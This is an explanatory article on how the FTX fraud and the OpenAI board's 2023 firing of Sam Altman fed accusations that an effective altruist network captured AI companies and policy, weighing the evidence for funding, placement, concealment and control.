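# How the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis fed the charge of "effective altruist capture"

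## What is effective altruism, and what does the charge of "capture" claim?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009 and uses evidence and reasoning to find how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Its best-known early causes were malaria nets and other cheap health measures in poor countries. Part of the movement later turned to artificial intelligence, fearing that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. Its donors became major backers of AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control.

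Critics charge that an effective altruist network has gained, or seeks, hidden control over AI companies and AI policy. Two events fed this charge. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of a fraud run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest funders. A year later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the board's members had ties to effective altruism.

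### From malaria nets to AI

The movement began in a small circle at Oxford. In November 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young, Ord's wife, launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The society lists Peter Singer, the philosopher whose ideas had inspired Ord, among its first 23 members. Within a year 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million, according to the society's own history.

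In 2011 the same circle started 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. It had no good word for the people it hoped to recruit and jokingly used "super-hardcore do-gooder". MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014) that about seventeen people voted on 5 December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" as the name of the charity that would hold both groups. He expected it to remain a legal entity with no public presence.

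Effective altruists rank causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do about it) and tractability (how much extra effort would help). They then look for the charity that achieves the most per dollar. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, calculated that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved more than 36,000 lives. That is about $5,000 a life.

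Similar arithmetic applies to jobs. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* puts the typical donation at 20–50% of salary and requires that the donor believe the work is at least harmless. Its example is Jeff Kaufman, a Google engineer who could donate $125,000 of the $250,000 he earns a year, nearly enough to pay two charity directors $65,000 each. The group says earning to give is not its top recommendation for most people, though many assume it is. Bankman-Fried said he had founded FTX to make money to give away.

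Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, came to prominence later. Its premises are that people who live later matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that actions today can predictably affect how their lives go. The argument depends heavily on how many future people there could be. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique by two researchers who study threats to human survival, cites a low estimate of 10^16 if humanity never leaves Earth. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10^16 × 10^-6 = 10^10 lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. People will tend to put preventing extinction ahead of fighting malaria if they accept this calculation, but not if they distrust tiny probabilities or doubt that merely possible people have claims on the living.

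Concern about AI came partly from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who studied such threats, and partly from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Large-scale funding followed when Open Philanthropy took up the cause. The grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its head, Karnofsky, set out the reasoning in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He feared misuse, such as by terrorists or authoritarian rulers, and accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. Few funders were paying for work on either. The argument relied far more on what might happen within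 twenty years than on distant generations, so a person could accept it without being a longtermist. Karnofsky also listed ways he might be wrong, including that his technical advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber" around him.

### Who paid before November 2022

In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors meant to give $46.1 billion to the movement's causes, about 85% of it from two sources. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) attributed $22.5 billion to Moskovitz and Tuna, $16.5 billion to the founders of FTX, and about $7 billion to everyone else. Todd called the numbers "very, very rough" and warned that the value of FTX could fall by 80% in a crash.

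These billions were expected future giving, much of it on paper. Actual donations were about $420 million a year, roughly 60% of them through Open Philanthropy. MIT Technology Review later described the $46 billion as money committed between 2015 and 2021, so readers can easily mistake it for money already spent.

AI received a minority of the money the movement's donors gave. MIT Technology Review counted $260 million from Open Philanthropy for AI risks since its founding. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) put Moskovitz and Tuna's giving at around $700 million a year, with global health the largest area. But the field of AI safety was small, so part of a large fortune could pay for much of it. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that, apart from Elon Musk, he knew of no private funder of similar size working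 on the problem.

Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker launched in 2022, had made 262 grants and investments by June of that year. Smaller donors also came from technology and cryptocurrency. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Musk had helped to start with $10 million. 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, written before FTX fell, also mentioned several early FTX employees and at least one unconnected billionaire who was earning to give.

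### Six claims in one charge

Critics tend to combine several allegations in the charge of capture. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe). The magazine paraphrased this as a $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires. That claim contains at least three allegations, namely that a few rich people provide the money, that they hide it, and that they produced the public's distrust. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors. Her work supports the first allegation, but tracing grants cannot establish the third, since people may distrust AI for reasons of their own.

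It helps to separate six claims, because the evidence for each is of a different kind.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A few donors pay for much of the AI safety field | Large funding from unrelated sources |
| Placement | The network's people hold posts of influence | Few such posts, or posts without a say |
| Concealment | The network hides these ties | Public records of grants, salaries and relationships |
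| Shared aim | Those people act for the ideology | Open disagreement among them, or other motives for what they did |
| Control | They decide outcomes | Decisions that they fought and lost |
| Private gain | The rules they seek enrich them or their allies | Rules that cost them money or leave them no richer |

Suppose a family foundation pays for most of a country's research on dam safety, and also pays the salary of an engineer on loan to the ministry that regulates dams. The foundation publishes both grants, and the ministry names the engineer's sponsor on its website. The engineer recommends yearly inspections, but after also hearing from the power companies and the treasury, the minister orders one every five years. The claims that the foundation funds the field and has placed someone in the ministry would be true. The claim that it hides these ties would be false, because both are public,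 and the claim that it controls the ministry would be false, because the minister didn't follow the engineer's recommendation. Even if the minister had ordered yearly inspections, that alone wouldn't prove control, because a recent dam failure might have led to the same order without the engineer.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is a real case of money and placement, but it was made openly. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million over three years and a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, and said the main benefit would be a part in the company's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A reader may think these ties far too close for a $30 million decision, which is a fair complaint about conflicts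 of interest, but the grant is poor evidence of concealment.

The movement also publicly discussed placing people in government. Todd wrote in 2021 that a number of people interested in effective altruism held senior government posts in Britain and the United States, and that one such person might achieve what would otherwise take thousands. Critics later turned the same observation into an accusation, as in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, about technology policy staff known as Horizon fellows.

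Shared aim is harder to test than either, because "ties" can mean anything from a lifelong pledge to a former employer's grant, and a list of them does not show what a person was trying to achieve with a given decision. Dario and Daniela Amodei, for example, went on to lead Anthropic, a rival AI company. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes deep effective altruist ties among the company's early staff and funders, but also that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist.

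### Two meanings of capture

Regulatory capture, in economics, happens when a regulated industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. For example, an airline might persuade the aviation authority to keep new competitors off its routes. The evidence for this kind of capture is who profits. Ideological capture instead means that officials or executives come to share or serve the beliefs of a particular group. Nobody has to make money from it, and the industry may lose a great deal.

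Critics often move from the claim that an ideological network has gained influence inside government to the claim that policy favors Silicon Valley. The headline of Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) combines the two, ending with "Silicon Valley Favoring AI Policies". The usual link is the argument that talk of future catastrophe diverts lawmakers from present harms and so spares companies the rules that would bind them now. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reports the first part of this argument, the complaint that a focus on catastrophe crowds out work on bias and misinformation. The second part needs separate evidence that lawmakers would otherwise have passed those rules.

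Sacks makes the opposite charge. According to Scribner, he accuses the same network of pushing for tougher regulation that could handicap American companies against foreign rivals. A single rule could fit both accusations only in special circumstances, for example if it burdened small developers so much more than large ones that it protected the incumbents. That would be regulatory capture in the strict sense, and a critic would have to analyze the costs of a particular rule to show it.

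The early record of the movement's largest funder fits neither version. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it might slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He also worried that people paid to think about misuse would have a reason to stir up attention and bring on regulation too soon. Sacks's objection to AI rules ten years later is similar.

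A post on the movement's own forum makes a version of the private-gain claim that is closer to the economists' sense of capture. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) argues that effective altruists went to work at AI companies, some of those companies became enormously valuable, and the employees' new wealth now funds organisations that evaluate the same companies. An organisation has an obvious conflict of interest if its donors hold stakes in the companies it evaluates, whatever anyone intended. These evaluators are donor-funded groups rather than government regulators, however, so calling this regulatory capture stretches the term.

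### The charge before FTX fell

Complaints about who set the movement's priorities are nearly as old as its interest in AI. In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews returned worried from an effective altruism conference in California and wrote a column about it. *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, summarised his view that the dominance of white men from the technology industry was shifting the movement's attention from global poverty to an AI apocalypse, and that its ideas reflected its members' class interests. Effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the criticisms deserved to be taken seriously, but that the movement had always been about challenging received wisdom. Matthews has since moved some way towards them. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) argues that a decade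 of progress in AI exposed the limits of mainstream predictions, but being right about the technology does not settle who should decide what to do about it.

Cremer and Kemp pressed that point in December 2021. They called the study of existential risk elitist, saying it was based in a few rich universities and funded by billionaires and millionaires who often also held advisory posts. They also said its influence on policy was growing, citing a report by the UN Secretary-General and advice to the British government. In a companion post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop publication for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy, though she did not know whether the fear was warranted. Several grantmakers replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and MacAskill offered to help fund more of it.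 Those promises offer some reassurance, but fear of losing grants can keep researchers quiet even if no funder would act on it. This was the most concrete harm anyone had alleged by then, and it concerned control over a research field, which is much less than control over companies or governments.

Some early attacks were not about power. *Defective Altruism*, published in Current Affairs in September 2022, mocked the movement's name as a boast of moral superiority. In October, a few weeks before FTX failed, Rebecca Ackermann's article in MIT Technology Review set out much of the later charge. She called effective altruism a conservative project that concentrated decisions in a small group of technocrats. Kemp told her that a few key funders with "a very particular ideology" selected, consciously or not, for ideas they liked. She also remarked that the movement's list of far-off threats happened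 to match its founders' own research interests, a mild form of the private-gain claim.

Her opening example was Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 on a platform of economic growth and pandemic preparedness. A political action committee set up by Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting him. Local people suspected Flynn of serving outside donors, and one called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Voters could see both the money and the attempt to put Flynn in office, and in the primary they chose Andrea Salinas, a more experienced Democrat.

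Such criticism was still a minority view. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay hostile to the movement, recalls that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* received largely positive attention in 2022, including a profile in the New Yorker, a review featured on the cover of Time and an endorsement from Musk. The public mood changed in mid-November, when FTX declared bankruptcy.

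## What did the FTX fraud have to do with effective altruism?

Bankman-Fried stole billions of dollars from FTX's customers. He had gone into finance on the advice of an effective altruist, and he supported the movement's causes during the fraud. Critics have drawn two conclusions: that effective altruist ideas led him to commit the fraud, and that the fraud exposed a plan to buy influence over politics and AI. Either could be true without the other, since he might have stolen for the sake of a philosophy without seeking power, or sought power for other reasons.

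### How the deposits reached Alameda

Bankman-Fried controlled two companies. Alameda Research, which he founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrency for its own profit. FTX, which he founded in 2019, was an exchange open to the public, where customers were trading $10–15 billion a day by 2022. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the federal appeals court opinion upholding his conviction, Judge Barrington Parker describes how money passed from one company to the other.

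Alameda was FTX's main market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that other customers can trade, so FTX had an ordinary business reason to give it some credit. But Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had built "special privileges" for Alameda into the exchange's code. These let Alameda withdraw unlimited amounts and gave it a $65 billion line of credit, at a company whose net assets were a little over $40 billion in late 2021. Some customers who thought they were depositing money with FTX were paying it into Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried told the public that FTX kept client money safe and did not invest it.

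Then cryptocurrency prices crashed. Alameda's net assets had dropped to about $10 billion by June 2022, and its lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. On 2 November a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

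A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years, though the defense had asked for five to seven, according to Axios' *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024). Kaplan also ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) lists losses of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, which together match the forfeiture.

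Bankman-Fried's main defense was that he expected everyone to get their money back. He testified that he had believed Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by $10 billion, even after counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. The courts held that this made no difference. Parker explains that the fraud on customers was complete as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, however sure he was of returning it. Similarly, a cashier who takes $1,000 from the till to bet on a horse has stolen it even if the horse wins and he puts the money back.

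Some of Bankman-Fried's bets made money, and White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that FTX's investments, particularly the one in Anthropic, substantially helped to repay customers. Bankman-Fried's Supreme Court lawyer, Jeffrey Fisher, goes further and argued to CNN that the victims did not lose money (Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026). Under the bankruptcy plan, which a court approved in October 2024, most customers were to receive about 118% of their accounts' value on the day FTX filed. But that valuation put a bitcoin at about $17,000, and the price had nearly quadrupled by the time the court approved the plan, so a customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX would get back enough to buy about a third of one.

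Kaplan refused a new trial in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge*, 2026), and the appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture on 12 June. Bankman-Fried took the case to the Supreme Court in September. He has also applied for a presidential pardon (Grinstein, *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, 2026), though Bitcoin Magazine reports that Trump has publicly ruled it out. White points out that, oddly, the application is for a pardon after completion of sentence. This would restore rights such as voting but would not get him out of prison, where he must otherwise stay until at least 2044.

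### From earning to give to the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism predated both companies. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with an interest in animal welfare when MacAskill met him for lunch in 2012 and suggested that he try earning to give. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary. He then worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism before starting Alameda, where many of the first employees also came from the movement.

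Once Sam Bankman-Fried was rich, he became effective altruism's best-known example of earning to give. Gizmodo reported after the collapse that he had promised to give away 99% of his wealth and took pride in driving a battered Toyota Corolla. Few other donors could match the scale of his giving. The FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September 2022 it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022), including $10 million to the startup HelixNano for work on COVID.

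The fund committed the $160 million but never paid all of it. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. Reynolds' *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that they left over possible "deception or dishonesty". The five people who signed the resignation letter included Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, and MacAskill, who advised it. They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022). Some of the projects at risk were in philosophy, mainly on AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects. Another Bankman-Fried foundation, Building a Stronger Future, put on hold its remaining payments to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom outside the movement.

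The fund's $160 million in grants equaled about 2% of what FTX's customers lost, so even if every dollar had come from customers, the grants would account for little of the missing money. They were also only about 1% of the $16.5 billion that Todd had expected FTX's founders to give eventually. The charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism later agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

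### The warnings of 2018

Leaders of the movement had reason to distrust Bankman-Fried four years before FTX failed. The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* recounts that in April 2018 a group of early Alameda employees, themselves aligned with effective altruism, tried to force him out because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to remove him, so they resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was then a trustee of the US branch, not to trust him. He stayed on its board until 2019.

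Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had taken similar concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky. MacAskill and Beckstead nevertheless went on to work with Bankman-Fried at the Future Fund. In March 2022, MacAskill texted Musk, who was thinking about the future of Twitter, and offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The messages later became public in a lawsuit.

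The employees who resigned could not have warned anyone that Bankman-Fried was stealing FTX deposits, because FTX did not exist yet. Their complaints were about his conduct at a private trading firm, and an outsider could have mistaken them for a quarrel between business partners. The law firm Mintz, which investigated for the Centre's parent charity, found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Professional investors missed it too, and lost $1.7 billion. But the former employees had given the charity enough reason to drop him as a trustee, and the philosopher enough reason to decline to vouch for him, even without proof of a crime.

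The episode is awkward for both the movement and the capture charge. It is evidence that money bought influence, but it was a donor who gained influence over effective altruists, who had strong reasons to think well of the person paying for their work. Cremer and Kemp had warned of a similar danger in research.

### Did the philosophy lead to the fraud?

The argument linking the FTX fraud to effective altruism rests on three ideas: the right action is the one that does the most good overall, a person who plans to give his money away should take large risks to make more of it, and rules against lying and stealing matter only because following them usually has good results. Somebody who believed all this, and was sure he could invest other people's deposits well, might conclude that he ought to take them.

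Bankman-Fried certainly held the view about risk. Most people would be foolish to stake a fortune on a coin toss, because a second billion dollars would improve their lives much less than the first. He thought this reasoning barely applied to a donor, since the second billion can buy about as many malaria nets as the first. Suppose such a donor can stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The bet multiplies his expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so by this reasoning he should take it each time it is offered. After ten bets his expected wealth is 1.02^10 ≈ 1.22 times what he started with, but the chance that he has any money left is 0.51^10 ≈ 0.0012, or about 1 in 840.

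In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen put a version of this game to Bankman-Fried, with the whole Earth as the stake, and he was willing to keep playing. Ellison told the jury that Bankman-Fried would toss a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. She also testified that he saw himself as a utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by their consequences, and did not think the usual rules against lying and stealing fitted that theory. She said working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal".

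So there is sworn evidence that he held each of the beliefs in the argument, but even if those beliefs are true, they do not justify what he did. A small donor need not worry much about losing everything, because other people will keep paying for malaria nets. Todd had expected FTX's founders to supply more than a third of all future donations to the movement's causes, so losing their money would do much more harm than doubling it would do good. A full calculation would also have included the harm to depositors, the chance of discovery and the damage to every cause he had supported.

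No BS Bitcoin's *Sam Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years in Prison for Fraud* quotes Kaplan as saying at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried regretted "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". Making that bet doesn't require a belief in effective altruism, since embezzlers with no interest in philosophy make it too.

Effective altruists replied that they had always warned against this kind of reasoning. On the day of the bankruptcy, MacAskill pointed to his book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that calculations in favor of doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice, and that such harm is plausibly wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. In September 2022, two months before the collapse, Karnofsky had written that maximizing "the good" at the expense of everything else is dangerous because people are never certain what the good is. He argued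 that the movement relied on its members' moderation to keep them from doing so. 80,000 Hours' advice on earning to give also ruled out harmful work.

So it would be unfair to claim that the movement recommended fraud. But "almost never" does little to restrain a man who is confident that his own case is the exception. If Ellison's account is right, Bankman-Fried had heard the standard arguments for following the rules and rejected them.

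He gave a different account of himself a few days after the bankruptcy, when Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him in an exchange of messages whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He said that was a lot of it, though not all. If that was true, the philosophy was more a part of his public image than a motive for the crime. But he is an unreliable witness. He said afterwards that he had not meant the messages for publication, and Neumeister reports that Kaplan found he had repeatedly committed perjury at his trial.

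Bankman-Fried's spending is better evidence. Parker lists unrelated investments, Alameda's losses, political contributions, personal real estate and "a lavish lifestyle". Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that he often objected to the large amounts spent on property and on deals with celebrities and stadiums. Some of that spending was advertising, which a donor trying to grow his company could defend, but personal real estate is much harder to defend as a way of doing the most good.

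Belief in effective altruism was a poor guide to who at Alameda and FTX would cheat. The employees who resigned in 2018 over Bankman-Fried's dishonesty shared many of his beliefs. Ellison and Singh, who took part in the fraud, also came from the movement. Lovely puts more weight on the company, which had essentially no institutional safeguards and a culture of hero worship around its founder. Bankman-Fried told the jury that FTX had no risk management team.

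Sam Bankman-Fried's beliefs probably made it easier for him to gamble with other people's money and to explain to colleagues why they should go along. The movement also gave him a good reputation and committed, trusting recruits. That is a serious criticism of effective altruism, but it does not show that he would have been honest without it.

### Did the stolen money buy influence?

Prosecutors thought influence was part of the motive. Damian Williams, the US attorney in charge of the case, said Bankman-Fried had used his customers' money "to expand his own power and influence" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*). Williams was referring to Bankman-Fried's personal power and did not accuse the effective altruism movement of anything.

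Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million under his own name before the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. Fortune (2024) reported that he and his lieutenants were together among the country's most prolific political donors and supported candidates from both parties. In their August 2023 indictment, prosecutors alleged that he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political contributions.

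Bankman-Fried hid some of his political donations. Singh testified that he signed blank checks, which helped conceal that donations came from FTX customers' funds. Ellison said customer money also went from FTX to Alameda and then to Bankman-Fried's lobbying organization, which spent it on congressional candidates and political action committees. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried told an interviewer that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but kept the Republican donations secret because journalists would have reacted badly.

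Sam Bankman-Fried concealed a great deal, including the source of his political donations and the extent of his support for Republicans. But he was open about his ties to effective altruism, which were the basis of his public image. The $11 million behind Carrick Flynn's campaign was also public.

Bankman-Fried had at least two political aims. One was to prevent pandemics, which was a theme of Flynn's campaign and the purpose of a lobbying group run by Bankman-Fried's brother. Another was to shape cryptocurrency regulation. He testified before Congress and supported a Senate bill that would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission authority over much of the trading on exchanges like his.

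Kemp raised the issue of regulatory capture in the Guardian in November 2022. As economists use the term, it fits the cryptocurrency lobbying well, because the owner of an exchange was trying to influence the rules for exchanges and stood to profit from them. It does not fit the pandemic spending, since FTX would have earned nothing from better vaccines. Neither campaign was about AI, and neither achieved much. Flynn lost his primary, and the cryptocurrency bill had not passed when FTX collapsed.

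The best evidence for a link to AI is FTX's investment in Anthropic, which the Trump administration's allies brought up again in 2026. In the spring of 2022, Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into Anthropic, most of the $580 million the company raised in that round. Their preferred shares later amounted to about 8% of the company. Dario Amodei has said that the shares carried no voting rights, and that he kept Bankman-Fried off the board because he had seen warning signs. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had obtained a seat on OpenAI's board when it gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, less than a sixteenth of what Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic.

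The bankruptcy estate sold FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. About two-thirds went in March for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund as the largest buyer, and the rest went by June for $452 million. The investment had made one of effective altruism's main donors a major early backer of an AI company whose founders had ties to the movement. It gave him a claim on Anthropic's profits but no formal control over its decisions, and the shares had new owners within about two years.

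### Trust after the collapse

Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed effective altruists in December 2022. Their satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Most still trusted the movement's organizations, but more than 30% said they had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders. The damage was probably greater than the survey showed, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer.

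The wider public was less likely to have an existing opinion of effective altruism. Earlier in 2022, the same group had found that only a few percent of American adults knew what it was. Many people who first heard of it that November learned of it as the philosophy of a man accused of fraud.

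## Why did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman?

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The four directors who voted to remove him included Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the two with ties to effective altruism. The directors said at the time that they could no longer rely on what Altman told them. Most of the evidence that has come out since, much of it under oath, supports that account of their motive. People still dispute whether he had deceived them and how much worries about AI safety contributed to their distrust.

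### How a nonprofit came to control the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches human abilities in every subject, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and wanted investors to help pay for it, so they announced a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that.

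The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would suffer. In 2025 the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the nonprofit still controls it.

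*Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, explained that only OpenAI's directors could replace a director, by majority vote, whereas shareholders can usually do this at a company. The board had six members by then. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors were Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

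Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes. If he and Brockman opposed it, the other four directors all had to agree, so the two with ties to effective altruism needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo.

### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job. He resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported.

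The directors had expected a calmer response. Sutskever later testified that he had not thought employees would "feel strongly either way". McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never demanded Altman's return and was preparing for the worst (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Whatever his intention, the offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave.

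Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday 19 November the directors said in a second statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and were sure of their decision.

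But the directors had lost the staff's support. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft. Murati's name was at the top, and Sutskever signed it too. He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor joined him, with Taylor as chairman. Altman later said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own (California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*).

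### The directors' explanation

OpenAI (2023) named Taylor and Summers as the committee in charge of the investigation. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not their report.

According to the summary, the board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons. The lawyers therefore accepted that the directors acted because they thought Altman had not been candid with them, but the summary contains no judgment on whether they were right.

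WilmerHale criticized how the board fired Altman. It found that the directors had acted in a hurry and had not warned important people, held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary deserves some caution. Taylor and Summers joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that product safety had nothing to do with the firing suited OpenAI, which had products to sell. Outsiders cannot compare the summary with the report. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was the firm's failure to tell the public what had happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026)). But the new leadership did not use the review to blame the old directors' ideology, though it could have. Taylor told reporters that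 the old directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

Toner had given much the same explanation in December 2023. She told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust and not AI safety, and wrote on X that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). In May 2024, she said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and had come to feel that it could not believe what Altman told it. She also accused him of lying to other directors to try to push her off the board (Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

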